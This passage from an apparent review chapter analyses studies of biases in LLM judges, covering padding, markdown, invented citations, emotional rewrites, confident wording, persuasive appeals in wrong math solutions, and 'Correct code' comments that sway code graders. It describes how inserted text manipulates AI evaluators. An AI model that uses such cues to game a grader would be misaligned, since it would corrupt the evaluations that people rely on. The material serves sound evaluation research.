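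GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers. Its accuracy fell from 86% to 72% when the worse answer was padded and rose to 95% when the better one was. The 2026 judges favor unpadded answers, which affects their accuracy almost only when the better answer is padded. Padding the worse answer barely changes their median accuracy (97% before, 98% after) because they had already rejected that answer. Padding the better answer lowers the median to 85%, and lowers GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy from 94% to 75%. CALM padded only the worse answer, so the newer judges appear almost unaffected by length on its test.

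OpenAI's three judges come closest to forming a series. Across them, the change goes from +9 to −4 to −19 when the better answer is padded, and from −16 to −61 to −77 when it is given an emotional tone. Size, training data and the use of reasoning all changed between generations, so the trend has no single identifiable cause.

Whether the penalty is a mistake depends on whether the padding made the answer worse. In the pen example, GPT-4-Turbo turned three short sentences into a paragraph full of phrases like "interestingly enough" and "quite simply". A reader could fairly think less of it, and a developer who uses verdicts in training would welcome a judge that marks filler down. But the padded answer then loses to one that GPT-4-Turbo wrote to be unclear. That might be the judge's error, or the padded answer might really be worse. Neither Ye and colleagues nor Lukassen and colleagues asked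 people to compare the edited pairs.

### Length and layout when the content is the same

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik avoids part of this difficulty by comparing two versions of the same answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the versions for 50 questions in mathematics, coding, creative writing, factual knowledge and instruction following. In the layout test, one version uses markdown formatting, such as headings, bullet points and bold text, and the other gives the same content in plain prose. Every judge evaluated each of these pairs in both orders. In the length test, one version averages 64 words, and the other expands it to an average of 178 words without adding facts. The score is the share of verdicts for the markdown or longer version minus the share for the other, so a judge that always declares a tie scores 0.

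| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for length | Chose markdown in the 30 pairs that people also judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 53% |
| Two human readers | | | 57% |

The length figures correct an earlier error. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the supposedly expanded answer was shorter than the original, and the earlier scoring, which went by the position of the answers, counted those pairs the wrong way round. The revised paper still states that all five judges prefer shorter answers, but its corrected figures show that both Gemini models and Llama prefer longer ones and that GPT-4o is neutral, as it nearly was in the rerun. The evidence that Claude Sonnet 4 prefers shorter answers is weak, because with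 50 pairs the standard error can be as large as 0.14.

As a control, Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length and paired each with the full version. The judges chose the full version in 88% to 100% of cases, so they can recognise when a longer answer is more complete. The judges differ in how they treat text that adds nothing.

Together with the rerun, these figures suggest that Google's judges went from preferring expanded answers in 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to marking padded ones down in 2026 (Gemini 3.8 Flash). The comparison is loose because Soumik's pairs have equal content, while CALM's have a better and a worse answer. But all five new judges in the rerun, from four developers, marked padded answers down.

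Length and polish can still help a bad answer. Subramanian also tested judges on CALM's padded worse answers, and the ordinary judges kept 94% to 99% of their verdicts. But style did affect them on RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs a right and a wrong answer in several styles, from concise to long and heavily formatted. The ordinary judges were 8.7 to 19.2 points less accurate when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one than when the right answer was. The loss was 19.2 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 11.3 for GPT-5.6 without reasoning, although the instructions told every judge not to reward length or formatting by themselves.

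The two results are consistent if judges have learned to recognise filler but still favour detail. CALM's padding repeats what the answer has already said, while an elaborate wrong answer in RM-Bench surrounds its mistake with more explanation and structure, which makes it look expert. CALM's pairs are also easy, with an original accuracy of about 97%, so a judge needs only a weak sense of quality to reject a longer, worse answer.

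Four of the five judges in the table above strongly favour markdown, perhaps because it is easier to read. To test this, Soumik and a volunteer read 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 63% and 50% of the time, an average of 57%, and agreed with each other on 53% of the pairs, barely more than chance. Soumik excluded a third volunteer, who picked the first answer every time. The margin of error on the 57% is about 13 points, so the gap between the human readers and the judges is clear for the Gemini models and Claude but thin for Llama. With only two readers, one of whom designed the study, the control is far from conclusive, but it agrees with the finding of Maia Polo and colleagues that judges reward bold text more than people do.

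The preference for markdown also varies by topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown for every mathematics pair, but their scores for creative writing were only +0.25 and 0.00. GPT-4o preferred prose for creative writing (−0.45). Soumik grants that the judges may be following a real advantage in technical answers, where lists and code blocks help. The human control pooled all topics, so it can't rule this out for mathematics alone.

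Neither Lukassen and colleagues nor Subramanian repeated the markdown test on the 2026 judges. In Soumik's results, most of the 2025 models showed a stronger bias toward markdown than GPT-4o from 2024, which gives no reason to expect that the bias is weakening. RM-Bench's results are consistent with this, but the benchmark varies length and layout together.

### Invented citations

The effect of citations reversed between generations of judges. Ye and colleagues described judges that openly favoured answers with a citation, even when the source was fake. In the rerun, only GPT-3.5 Turbo still did. GPT-4o already marked citations down, and all five newer judges did so more strongly when the better answer had one. Their median accuracy rose from 67% to 89% when the worse answer had a citation and fell to 31% when the better answer did. Lukassen and colleagues point out that the rise should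 not count in the judges' favour.

The fall to 31% is not clearly an error either, since some of the invented citations are absurd. One question lists the stages of a bird's life and asks for the last step. GPT-4-Turbo supported the answer that the bird leaves its nest with an invented quotation from Nelson Mandela, supposedly from a 1994 interview. It is sensible for a judge to trust an answer less after such a citation. The dataset's label records which answer was better before the edit, so it may no longer be correct.

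More capable judges should also be better at spotting a source that does not exist, so a stronger reaction could be a sign of knowledge. The results by citation type give this explanation mixed support. With the citation on the better answer, the median 2026 judge kept 59% of its verdicts for quotations, 60% for books and 69% for web addresses. If judges reacted only to absurdity, the invented books should have done less damage than the quotations, but they did about as much. However, the book citations follow a template that leaves the odd label "topic:" in the middle of the reference, which may reveal that they are fake.

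Subramanian reports that adding fake citations to the worse answer changed about 30% of each ordinary judge's verdicts, including those of Claude Opus 5.5 with thinking. Subramanian did not report which way the verdicts moved, but in the rerun the same placement made judges more accurate, so many of the changed verdicts probably went from wrong to right. The 30% also includes some noise, because Subramanian did not repeat a prompt to measure and subtract it.

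Subramanian also used flawed citations, taken from the set that Ye and colleagues had released. Lukassen and colleagues found that most of these belong to other questions, apparently because of a mix-up after GPT-4-Turbo wrote them. A judge has even more reason to distrust a citation on an unrelated subject than a plausible fake. Lukassen and colleagues generated new citations for the rerun.

Together, the two studies show that citations still affect 2026 judges, but now make them favor an answer less. The studies don't settle whether this is a blind spot. This matters for assistants that cite their sources, because a judge that also distrusted genuine references would push a model in training to stop giving them.

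### Emotional tone

An emotional rewrite of the better answer overturns more verdicts than any other cue. The excess of 29 to 38 for the 2026 judges understates this effect because it averages over rewrites of both answers, and rewriting the worse answer changes almost nothing. The median 2026 judge kept 56% of its verdicts when the better answer was rewritten in a cheerful tone, 25% when the tone was sad, 24% when it was fearful and 20% when it was angry. Its accuracy fell from 97% to 30%, while GPT-4o's fell from 99% to 38%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell much less, from 87% to 71%.

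Subramanian found the same with other judges and a prompt that asked for no explanation. After an angry, fearful or sad rewrite of the better answer, the ordinary judges kept only 9% to 42% of their verdicts. GPT-5.6 without reasoning kept 9% on angry rewrites, and Opus 5.5 with reasoning kept 42% on sad ones. But both studies used the same 150 questions and the same released rewrites, so their agreement shows that the reaction is stable across judges and prompts, not that the rewrites are a fair test.

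There is good reason to doubt that they are. GPT-4-Turbo made the worse answer in each pair less clear and coherent while keeping it correct. An emotional rewrite can damage the same qualities in the better answer and so remove its only advantage. One angry answer to a question about the price of two cars opens with "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" Many users would prefer the sloppy but friendly answer, and a judge instructed to consider helpfulness could defend that choice. Lukassen and colleagues also raise the clarity problem and say that only rewrites that hold clarity fixed could show how much of the effect comes from tone.

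Subramanian tried to answer the objection by having GPT-5.6 and Opus 5.5, both with reasoning, compare every rewrite with its original. A rewrite passed only if both models found its final answer and substance unchanged. The pass rate was 6% for the quotations and between 83% and 100% for every other kind of edit. Restricting the test to the rewrites that passed hardly changed the results, and Subramanian concludes that the tone effect is a bias in the judges and not a result of the rewriting.

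The audit supports a weaker claim because it checked only the content, while the objection is about clarity and manner, which can suffer even when the content stays intact. The auditors were also two of the models under test, so they may share whatever makes the judges react as they do. A few dozen human comparisons of the edited pairs, like Soumik's for markdown, would be more informative than any number of additional model judges.

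Lukassen and colleagues also checked whether different judges changed their verdicts on the same prompts, which would suggest that the flips don't come from quirks of individual judges, and found a large overlap. Averaged over the tests, when one 2026 judge flipped on a prompt, another flipped on it 30% of the time, compared with 10% when the first did not flip. For tone, the figures are 81% and 10%. The typed decision models flipped on largely the same prompts as the 2026 judges, with a correlation of 0.95 between the two groups' prompt effects. The calculation does not cover GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, so it can't show whether judges of 2024 and 2026 flip on the same prompts.

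Part of the overlap for tone comes from the experiment's design. Rewrites of the worse answer almost never flip a verdict, while rewrites of the better one flip about 69%. Two judges that flipped independently at those rates would already give figures of roughly 67% and 18%. The observed 81% and 10% show more overlap than this, so some rewrites of the better answer mislead nearly every judge and others mislead few. Lukassen and colleagues suggest that those items may be hard for any model, or that their rewrites may change more than the tone. In the second case, some of the apparent shared blind spot would be judges correctly marking down answers that GPT-4-Turbo had made worse.

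Another result from Subramanian suggests caution about edits that a model makes automatically. EvalBiasBench consists of 80 handwritten pairs of answers designed to mislead a judge in six ways, for example with a longer but worse answer. GPT-5.6 and Opus 5.5 chose correctly in 96% to 98% of these pairs, and Haiku 5.5 in 76%. The strongest judges of 2026 are thus rarely misled by the handwritten pairs, but an angry paragraph from GPT-4-Turbo changes most of their verdicts. This contrast is only weak evidence that the rewrites themselves account for part of the effect, because the benchmark is small and doesn't test emotional tone.

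## Larger and smaller models of one family on the same test

Giving several sizes of one model family the same test comes closer to isolating the effect of scale than comparing generations does. One company built all the models in a family with much the same data and methods, so a steady trend from smallest to largest probably comes from size.

Models in one family can differ in more than size. A developer may train the small models partly on the outputs of the large ones, or adjust the final stage of training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, for each size. Parameter counts can also be misleading. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for example, uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at each step. OpenAI does not publish the sizes of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so we know only which is larger.

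### JudgeBiasBench

Zhou and colleagues built JudgeBiasBench from a public collection of answer pairs in which people had marked the better answer. They drew 500 pairs for each of twelve cues. For seven cues of style and wording, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both answers, weakening the cue in the better one and adding it to the worse one. For the other five, the researchers only swapped the answers' order or inserted text: a claim that most people prefer the worse answer, a phrase that makes the second answer look like a correction of the first, or an opening sentence in the better answer that states the writer's gender or race.

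A rewrite can change which answer is better. In one case, a rewrite meant to improve only the layout turned the worse answer into a useful guide. To catch such cases, Zhou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the rewritten pairs and the pairs with an added identity, and kept only those where its verdict matched the original human label. This removed 42% of the length pairs, 39% of the layout pairs and 30% of the confident-wording pairs.

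The filter also removes pairs in which the cue misled Gemini 2.5 Pro. The benchmark therefore underrepresents the pairs most likely to mislead a strong judge, which may make strong judges look more robust than they are. Two doctoral students checked 100 of the remaining pairs and found the cue present in 95 and the order of quality intact in 97. They did not check the discarded pairs.

The table gives the bias sensitivity rate, the share of originally correct verdicts that became wrong, for five of the eighteen judges.

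| Cue | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | o4-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 66.0% | 36.2% | 41.2% | 30.5% | 11.2% |
| Citations | 28.2% | 20.9% | 12.9% | 5.6% | 3.1% |
| Attractive layout | 41.1% | 42.2% | 22.4% | 13.7% | 22.1% |
| Confident wording | 35.3% | 23.3% | 17.7% | 10.3% | 5.9% |
| Agreement with the user | 39.7% | 27.6% | 26.9% | 14.8% | 8.1% |
| Emotional tone | 22.3% | 12.3% | 10.6% | 8.3% | 5.5% |
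| Specific-sounding detail | 45.5% | 15.9% | 12.5% | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Writer's gender | 16.3% | 22.0% | 21.7% | 18.9% | 10.3% |
| Writer's race | 21.7% | 28.8% | 29.5% | 25.5% | 12.7% |
| Claimed majority | 43.6% | 31.0% | 21.7% | 8.8% | 19.5% |
| Second answer framed as a correction | 13.5% | 33.7% | 7.1% | 8.5% | 11.9% |
| Answer order | 52.8% | 30.0% | 45.8% | 9.1% | 9.6% |
| Overall | 35.2% | 26.9% | 22.2% | 12.3% | 10.2% |

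For the better judges, the rate overstates how much the cues lower accuracy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 correct verdicts to wrong ones but also 291 wrong verdicts to correct ones, so its accuracy fell only from 83.9% to 81.8%. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 1,087 correct verdicts to wrong ones and 118 wrong verdicts to correct ones, and its accuracy fell from 69.1% to 47.6%.

The table is weak evidence about the effect of size, because these judges also differ in maker, generation and reasoning training. It does show that size isn't the only factor. Zhou and colleagues also tested reward models, including two built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Both were 83% accurate on unedited pairs, but their sensitivity was 11.4% and 23.3%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower figure to a larger and cleaner set of training preferences.

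### Confident wording

The test of confident wording pairs a worse answer that sounds certain with a better one that does not. For example, when a user asks for 2 plus 2 "but spooky", the better answer gives 4 in a spooky voice and the worse one says the result is "undoubtedly" 666. On the 351 pairs that passed the filter, 35.3% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct verdicts became wrong, as did 17.7% of Qwen3-8B's, 10.3% of o4-mini's and 5.9% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

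Claude's 5.9% is about 18 verdicts out of 306, and some may be noise, since GPT-4o changed 4.6% of its verdicts on a plain repeat in Lukassen and colleagues' rerun. Confident wording may therefore have almost no effect on the best judge in this test, but its effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo is far too large to be noise.

Models fine-tuned for judging did worse. Prometheus-7B lost 68.4% of its correct verdicts, and Selene-1-Mini, which has 8 billion parameters, lost 43.8%. They may have learned during fine-tuning to associate a confident tone with quality, since confident answers are often right.

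The design can't separate a reward for confidence from a penalty for hedging, because the rewriting changed both answers at once. The difference matters in training, where a judge that rewards confidence teaches a model to overstate its certainty and one that penalizes hedging teaches it to hide real doubt.

### A ladder of trained judges

Zhou and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters after giving each one training meant to remove the biases. GPT-4o wrote extra wrong answers that prominently displayed a cue, then checked that the good answer was still better, which eliminated 11.9% of the wrong answers. Each judge first learned from 100 of GPT-4o's worked verdicts per cue, then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded verdicts matching the label and penalised badly formatted replies.

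The training cut the sensitivity of Qwen2.5-7B from 26.9% to 10.8%. The same programme without the cue pairs cut it only to 20.7%, so the cue pairs accounted for much of the reduction. They also lowered the judge's agreement with the labels on JudgeBench, from 53.4% of pairs to 49.7%.

The trained judge may not have learned to ignore the cues. It was right on 72.1% of the original pairs and 77.4% of the edited ones, whereas a judge that ignored the cues should do about equally well on both. The cue was on the worse answer throughout the training data and in most of the test, so the judge could score well by treating it as a sign of a bad answer. To test this, Zhou and colleagues would need to add confident wording or a citation to the better answer.

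As the trained judges got larger, they became less sensitive to the cues, and their accuracy rose both with and without them. The trained reward models had low sensitivity at every size. Zhou and colleagues conclude that larger judges that write out their verdicts rely less on superficial cues. That may be right, but the larger models may instead have learned more from the training. The comparison across sizes is good evidence that scale helps a developer who trains a judge against known cues, but weaker evidence about off-the-shelf models.

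### Persuasive phrasing in wrong solutions

Off-the-shelf model families show a less consistent pattern across sizes. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write wrong solutions to 540 mathematics problems, with errors of calculation, logic or notation. They added a persuasive sentence to each solution and had 14 judges mark it from 0 to 5. The sentences were of seven kinds: appeals to the judge's earlier marks (which they call consistency), a claimed majority, flattery, reciprocity (effort deserves a fair return), pity, approval by an expert, and the judge's identity as a logical grader. The study treats these sentences as deliberate manipulation, but its design is the same as in any test of a surface cue.

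The Qwen2.5 family gives the longest ladder. The table shows the average change in marks across the six sources of problems.

| Phrasing | 1B | 3B | 7B | 14B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by an expert | +8.6% | +5.4% | +3.4% | +1.4% | +0.9% |
| Appeal to consistency | +3.7% | +8.5% | +7.9% | +2.4% | +4.0% |
| Claimed majority | −0.3% | −2.5% | +3.0% | +1.4% | −0.4% |

The effect of expert approval shrinks with each increase in model size. Appeals to consistency have their largest effect on the 3B and 7B models and their smallest on the 14B model, but the effect grows again at 72B. Hwang and colleagues conclude that greater size does not substantially reduce the weakness, and suggest that stronger models may understand persuasion better and so respond to it more. The table's results for appeals to consistency support that conclusion, but those for expert approval contradict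 it. The 72B model also gave lower marks to solutions that included pleas for pity on all six sources, while the 14B model gave them higher marks on five of the six.

The study calls GPT-4o the most robust model in the evaluation, but this holds only among the four judges in the main comparison, which leaves out GPT-4o mini. It later says that GPT-4o is more susceptible than GPT-4o mini, based on a count of every case in which the mark rose, however slightly. GPT-4o's marks rose in 14 of 42 cases and GPT-4o mini's in 11 or 12, a difference too small to mean much. On average, the phrasing lowered GPT-4o's marks by 0.7% and GPT-4o mini's by 1.0%.

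Counting score increases also overstates the disadvantage of larger models elsewhere. Llama 3.1 70B has more increases than the 8B version, but many are below 1%. The 8B model's scores change more, often downwards, and a claim of expert approval lowered them by 13% on one source.

These effects are small compared with the marks the wrong solutions initially received. Qwen2.5-72B gave them an average of about 3.4 out of 5, and an appeal to consistency added about 0.13. The prompt also asks the judge to consider clarity and completeness, so a wrong solution can earn some credit, but 3.4 is generous. Combining two kinds of phrasing raised marks more, by up to 10.6% for the 14B model.

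Hwang and colleagues also tried two counter-prompts on the 14B model. Telling it to ignore attempts at persuasion reduced the effect of appeals to consistency and pity, but not of appeals to reciprocity or identity. Asking it to reason step by step tended to make the problem worse, because the model included the persuasive sentence in its reasons for the mark. They tested neither prompt on models of other sizes, and a larger model might follow the instruction better.

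### Comments in code

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, ran a similar test on computer programs. They took 2,000 programs in five languages that people had submitted to beginners' contests, half of them correct, and removed the comments. They then made edits that don't change what a program does, and asked six judges to reason briefly and say whether each program was correct. One edit inserts the comment "Correct code", a minimal example of confident wording. Another adds comments that misdescribe what the program does.

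Moon and colleagues report that model size does not predict robustness. Their main evidence is that the misleading description shifted accuracy by 20.8 percentage points for GPT-4o and 16.1 for GPT-4o mini, and by 19.1 for Llama 3.1 70B and 11.7 for the 8B version. The larger model looks worse in both families, but the acceptance rates behind these figures, averaged over the five languages, suggest a different reading.

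| Judge | Accepts correct code: no comment | Accepts correct code: misleading description | Accepts wrong code: no comment | Accepts wrong code: "Correct code" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 44% | 18% | 10% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 62% | 40% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 5% | 10% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 25% | 21% | 43% |

Llama 3.1 8B rejects most correct programs even without an added comment, so its acceptance rate can't fall much in absolute terms. As a share of the correct programs each model accepted before the comment was added, the drop is 78% for Llama 3.1 8B and 52% for the 70B model, and 59% for GPT-4o mini and 28% for GPT-4o. By this measure, the larger model in each family is more robust.

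Neither measure is obviously right, because the judges differ so much in strictness. A common compromise is to compare odds, the number of acceptances per rejection. The misleading description divides the odds of accepting a correct program by 3.9 for GPT-4o and 3.5 for GPT-4o mini, and by 3.3 for Llama 70B and 5.6 for Llama 8B. Size makes no consistent difference here, as Moon and colleagues concluded, and there is no sign that a larger model generally does worse. The larger model in each family is less affected by the "Correct code" comment, which multiplies the odds of accepting a wrong program by 1.6 for GPT-4o and 1.9 for GPT-4o mini, and by 2.9 for Llama 70B and 4.8 for Llama 8B.

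A misleading description may be harder to resist because comments are normally a legitimate source of information about a program, and human reviewers often rely on them too. The words "Correct code" give no information about the program, so a judge that can check it doesn't need them.

Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 36.5% of wrong Python programs when they were unedited, and 53% after Moon and colleagues lengthened them with eight unused functions. Replacing variable names with random letters also tended to make judges more lenient, although people find such code harder to read. Having Gemini write test cases before judging cut the average shift on wrong programs from 8.4 to 4.1 points, but lowered its accuracy on unedited code from 71.6% to 66.8%.

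Comments aside, the table also shows that the larger judges are more accurate overall but more lenient. GPT-4o accepts four times as many wrong programs as GPT-4o mini, and Llama 70B accepts twice as many as Llama 8B.

### Leniency towards weak research proposals

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a very different task in *SoundnessBench*. They collected 1,099 machine-learning papers submitted to the ICLR conference between 2022 and 2026 and reduced each to its hypothesis and experimental plan, without the results. They kept papers that the conference's reviewers had scored clearly high or clearly low for soundness, and the judge has to tell the two groups apart. Twelve leading models approved an average of 74% of the weak proposals.

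Ho and colleagues also tested six Qwen3.5 models, from 2 to 122 billion parameters. From the 2B to the 35B model, the share of sound proposals recognised as sound rose from 71.8% to 92.8%, while the share of weak ones recognised as weak fell from 31.0% to 19.2%. They conclude that larger models become more permissive, but the share of weak proposals recognised rose to 26.6% for the 122B model.

| Qwen3.5 model | Approves sound proposals | Approves weak proposals | Difference |
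|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 71.8% | 69.0% | 2.8 |
| 27B | 92.5% | 76.4% | 16.1 |
| 35B (about 3B used per step) | 92.8% | 80.8% | 12.0 |
| 122B (about 10B used per step) | 90.6% | 73.4% | 17.2 |

The 2B model recognizes 31% of weak proposals, but this shows little ability to judge them, because it rejects sound proposals almost as often. The larger models tell the two apart better, though still poorly, and they approve more proposals of both kinds. Both changes affect the share of weak proposals a model recognizes, so that figure alone can't separate them.

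This leniency could be a response to surface cues, such as a long proposal with many experiments and familiar datasets. Ho and colleagues argue against this by testing crude rules that classify proposals by length, number of experiments or number of stated risks. These rules reject too many sound proposals, whereas the models approve too many weak ones. But this shows only that the models do not apply those rules with those cut-offs, since a model could favour longer proposals and still approve nearly all of them. The length rule separates sound proposals from weak ones slightly better than the average model does, with a difference of 21.8 points against 18.0, although Ho and colleagues set its cut-off using the benchmark's own labels.

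Other results suggest that the models are generally optimistic. When Ho and colleagues told them to answer "low" unless the evidence was compelling, average approval of weak proposals fell from 74% to 20%, but recognition of sound ones also fell, from 92% to 36%. GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal under this instruction. A judge whose standard shifts this much after one instruction probably has no firm threshold. Larger models still had no consistent advantage, as recognition of sound proposals in the Qwen3.5 family ranged from 1.4% to 32.4% with no steady trend by size.

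The 35B model approved almost the same share of weak proposals before its assistant training (81.0%) as after it (80.8%), so training for politeness does not seem to explain these approvals. The models' judgments also depended on the proposals' content. When Ho and colleagues replaced the datasets and metrics in 100 sound proposals with ones from an unrelated field, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%.

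GPT-5.4 noticed that a speech-processing proposal promising greater efficiency included no measure of efficiency, but approved it anyway, citing its established datasets and sensible comparisons. These features are real signs of quality, so they are not strictly surface cues, but a judge can give them too much weight. The leniency is best described as a separate optimism, which these conventional features may reinforce. To measure how much they contribute, someone would have to polish a weak proposal without fixing its flaw and ask the judge again.

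The reviewers' labels are a possible weakness because the reviewers saw the results and the models did not. Twelve machine-learning researchers therefore judged 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. Ho and colleagues found that, within this set, the models wrongly approved 64.8% of the proposals the researchers called unsound and 65.3% of those the reviewers had labeled unsound.

### Why scale helps on some tests and not others

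Much of the disagreement comes from the judging format. Suppose that a judge's opinion of an answer is

$$s = aq + bc$$

where $q$ is the answer's quality, $a$ is how well the judge perceives quality, $c$ is 1 if the answer carries the cue and 0 if not, and $b$ is how much the cue impresses the judge. In a pairwise comparison with the cue on the worse answer, the judge errs when $b$ is greater than $a$ times the difference in quality. A larger model with a better grasp of quality will make fewer errors even if the cue impresses it just as much. When the judge marks one answer at a time, the cue adds $b$ to the mark whatever the value of $a$.

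In an invented example, two answers differ in quality by 1, and the worse one has a cue with $b = 0.6$. A small judge with $a = 0.5$ chooses the worse answer, and a large judge with $a = 2$ chooses the better one. If each judge marks the worse answer alone, the cue raises both marks by 0.6. The large judge therefore looks robust in the pairwise test but no better than the small one in the marking test, even though $b$ is the same for both.

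This fits the studies fairly well. JudgeBiasBench compares pairs, and its filter favours pairs with a difference in quality that a strong model can detect. Hwang and colleagues measure marks, and found no steady benefit from size for appeals to consistency. Accepting or rejecting a program falls in between, since a judge that clearly recognises a program as right has more margin before a comment changes its verdict. SoundnessBench measures where the judge draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable, which a better grasp of quality does not determine.

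Claims of expert approval lost their effect on marks as the Qwen2.5 models grew, so the format does not explain everything, and $b$ can shrink with size for some cues. One possible reason is that "an expert checked this" and "Correct code" are claims about the answer, which a capable judge can test by checking the answer. An appeal to the judge's earlier marks is not about the solution, so being better at mathematics does not help the judge refute it. This explanation is a guess from two studies with small effects.

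Two studies of tasks other than judging also suggest that models may not become steadily less biased or easily swayed as they grow. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, gave 45 models multiple-choice problems built around eight human biases, such as anchoring on the first number mentioned, and report that having more than 32 billion parameters reduced bias in 39.5% of cases. Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, asked 19 models how confident scientists are in climate claims while a user insisted on a wrong answer. Resistance did not rise steadily with size, and in some families, some small and medium-sized models were the most easily swayed.

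If larger judges mainly prefer the better answer by a wider margin, cues can still mislead them when two answers are close in quality. Ye and colleagues saw a sign of this in CALM, where cues changed more verdicts on the pairs with the smaller quality gap. Close pairs are common when a developer compares two strong models or trains a good one further. Researchers could test whether size mainly widens the margin by giving off-the-shelf models of several sizes the same edited answers, both singly and in pairs, with the cue on the better answer as often as on the worse one.

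## Matched judges with and without reasoning training

Researchers match judges with and without reasoning in two ways. Some studies compare two models built on the same base model, only one of which went through reasoning training. Others use a single model and switch its thinking on and off. Comparing two models captures everything the extra training changed, including habits unrelated to thinking. Switching isolates the effect of thinking because the model's parameters stay the same.

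### DeepSeek-R1, V3 and a distilled Llama

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, compared two pairs of separate models, with one model in each pair trained to reason. The Chinese company DeepSeek built the first pair, V3 and R1, on the same base model and trained R1 to reason by reinforcement learning. The second pair is Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and R1-70b, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning that Llama model on R1's written reasoning, a procedure called distillation. The study also included GPT-4o as a comparison without reasoning training.

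The models chose the better of two answers in four preference sets of 100 pairs each. They also answered ten-option exam questions in four factual sets, with 100 questions each on mathematics, chemistry, history and psychology. The factual sets test how well a model holds on to its own answer, which is close to judging but not the same, since the model does not grade anyone's answer.

The researchers tested whether judges defer to authority on the exam questions by adding a sentence in which, for example, a renowned Harvard professor endorses a wrong option. The table gives the judges' accuracy in per cent before and after this change.

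| Subject | V3 | R1 | Llama 3.3 | R1-70b | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60 → 33 | 94 → 91 | 41 → 29 | 57 → 38 | 53 → 43 |
| Chemistry | 51 → 20 | 91 → 78 | 40 → 20 | 40 → 38 | 53 → 38 |
| History | 67 → 49 | 69 → 52 | 69 → 52 | 61 → 29 | 74 → 75 |
| Psychology | 78 → 66 | 82 → 70 | 76 → 70 | 71 → 45 | 80 → 78 |

In mathematics R1 lost 3 points and V3 lost 27. In history they lost 17 and 18, and in psychology 12 each. An obvious explanation is that a model that can solve the problem can compare its own result with the professor's, but reasoning can't supply a historical fact that the model never learned. With 100 questions per subject, the margin of error on the difference between two models' losses is roughly 15 points, so this test could miss a modest advantage for R1 in history. The gap in mathematics is well outside that margin, and the gap in chemistry is just outside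 it.

GPT-4o's results complicate the explanation. GPT-4o was about as accurate as R1 in history and psychology, had no reasoning training, and lost almost no accuracy when the professor endorsed an answer. Something else in its training must have led it to discount such endorsements. In these two subjects, the choice of developer mattered more than reasoning training.

The distilled model, R1-70b, seems to have fared worse than the Llama it came from. It lost 32 points in history, where Llama lost 17, and 26 in psychology, where Llama lost 6. But R1-70b's scores are too erratic to show that a model which has only copied the look of reasoning is easier to mislead. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy without any cue separately for each of their four tests. In mathematics, R1-70b scored 37%, 57%, 56% and 45%. In psychology it scored between 71% and 75% in three of the tests and about 9% in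 the other, roughly what guessing among ten options would give, which suggests a fault in that run. R1's mathematics score stayed between 92% and 97%, and V3's between 54% and 60%. The comparison of R1 with V3 is therefore much more reliable than the one between R1-70b and Llama.

### Claimed majorities

In the claimed-majority test, the judge was told that 90% of people prefer the worse answer. Wang and colleagues write that reasoning models tend to be more vulnerable to this cue and show no improvement over ordinary models, but their own results suggest that reasoning models are less vulnerable. The table averages the four preference sets.

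| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy with claimed majority | Verdicts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 71% | 39% | 67% |
| R1 | 70% | 50% | 77% |
| Llama 3.3 | 74% | 37% | 61% |
| R1-70b | 68% | 40% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 73% | 66% | 90% |

R1 lost less accuracy than V3 on all four sets, and R1-70b lost less than Llama on three. The heading makes sense only if GPT-4o stands for all ordinary models. R1 was still easy to sway. With the cue present, it chose the right answer from two options half the time, the same as chance.

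The prompt probably explains part of these losses. In the example that Wang and colleagues print, the judge must reply with a single letter, so an ordinary model cannot reason about the claim in writing before it answers, while a reasoning model can. GPT-4o lost 7 points in this test. When Lukassen and colleagues asked it for a short explanation first, the same kind of claim changed only 3 of its verdicts per 100 beyond chance. Asking for an explanation might have protected V3 and Llama too.

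On the exam questions, a claimed majority did less harm than the professor. V3 fell from 56% to 54% in mathematics and from 53% to 47% in chemistry. R1 fell from 92% to 82% in mathematics, a bigger loss than V3's, but R1 had more right answers to lose, and it kept 82% of its answers compared with V3's 76%. In chemistry, R1 rose from 76% to 81%. The history figures for R1 and R1-70b are identical to their psychology figures, and R1's 82% in history is well above the 69% to 74% it scored in the other tests, so the history figures are almost certainly a copying error.

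The authority test was different on the preference sets, where it added an invented academic reference to the worse answer. Accuracy mostly held steady, but on one set it rose by 13 points for R1 and 14 for GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues suggest that the reference makes the judge check more thoroughly. Since GPT-4o gained as much as R1, a simpler explanation is that the judges count invented citations against an answer, as the 2026 rerun of CALM found for GPT-4o and all the newer judges.

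### Later answers and words that imitate second thoughts

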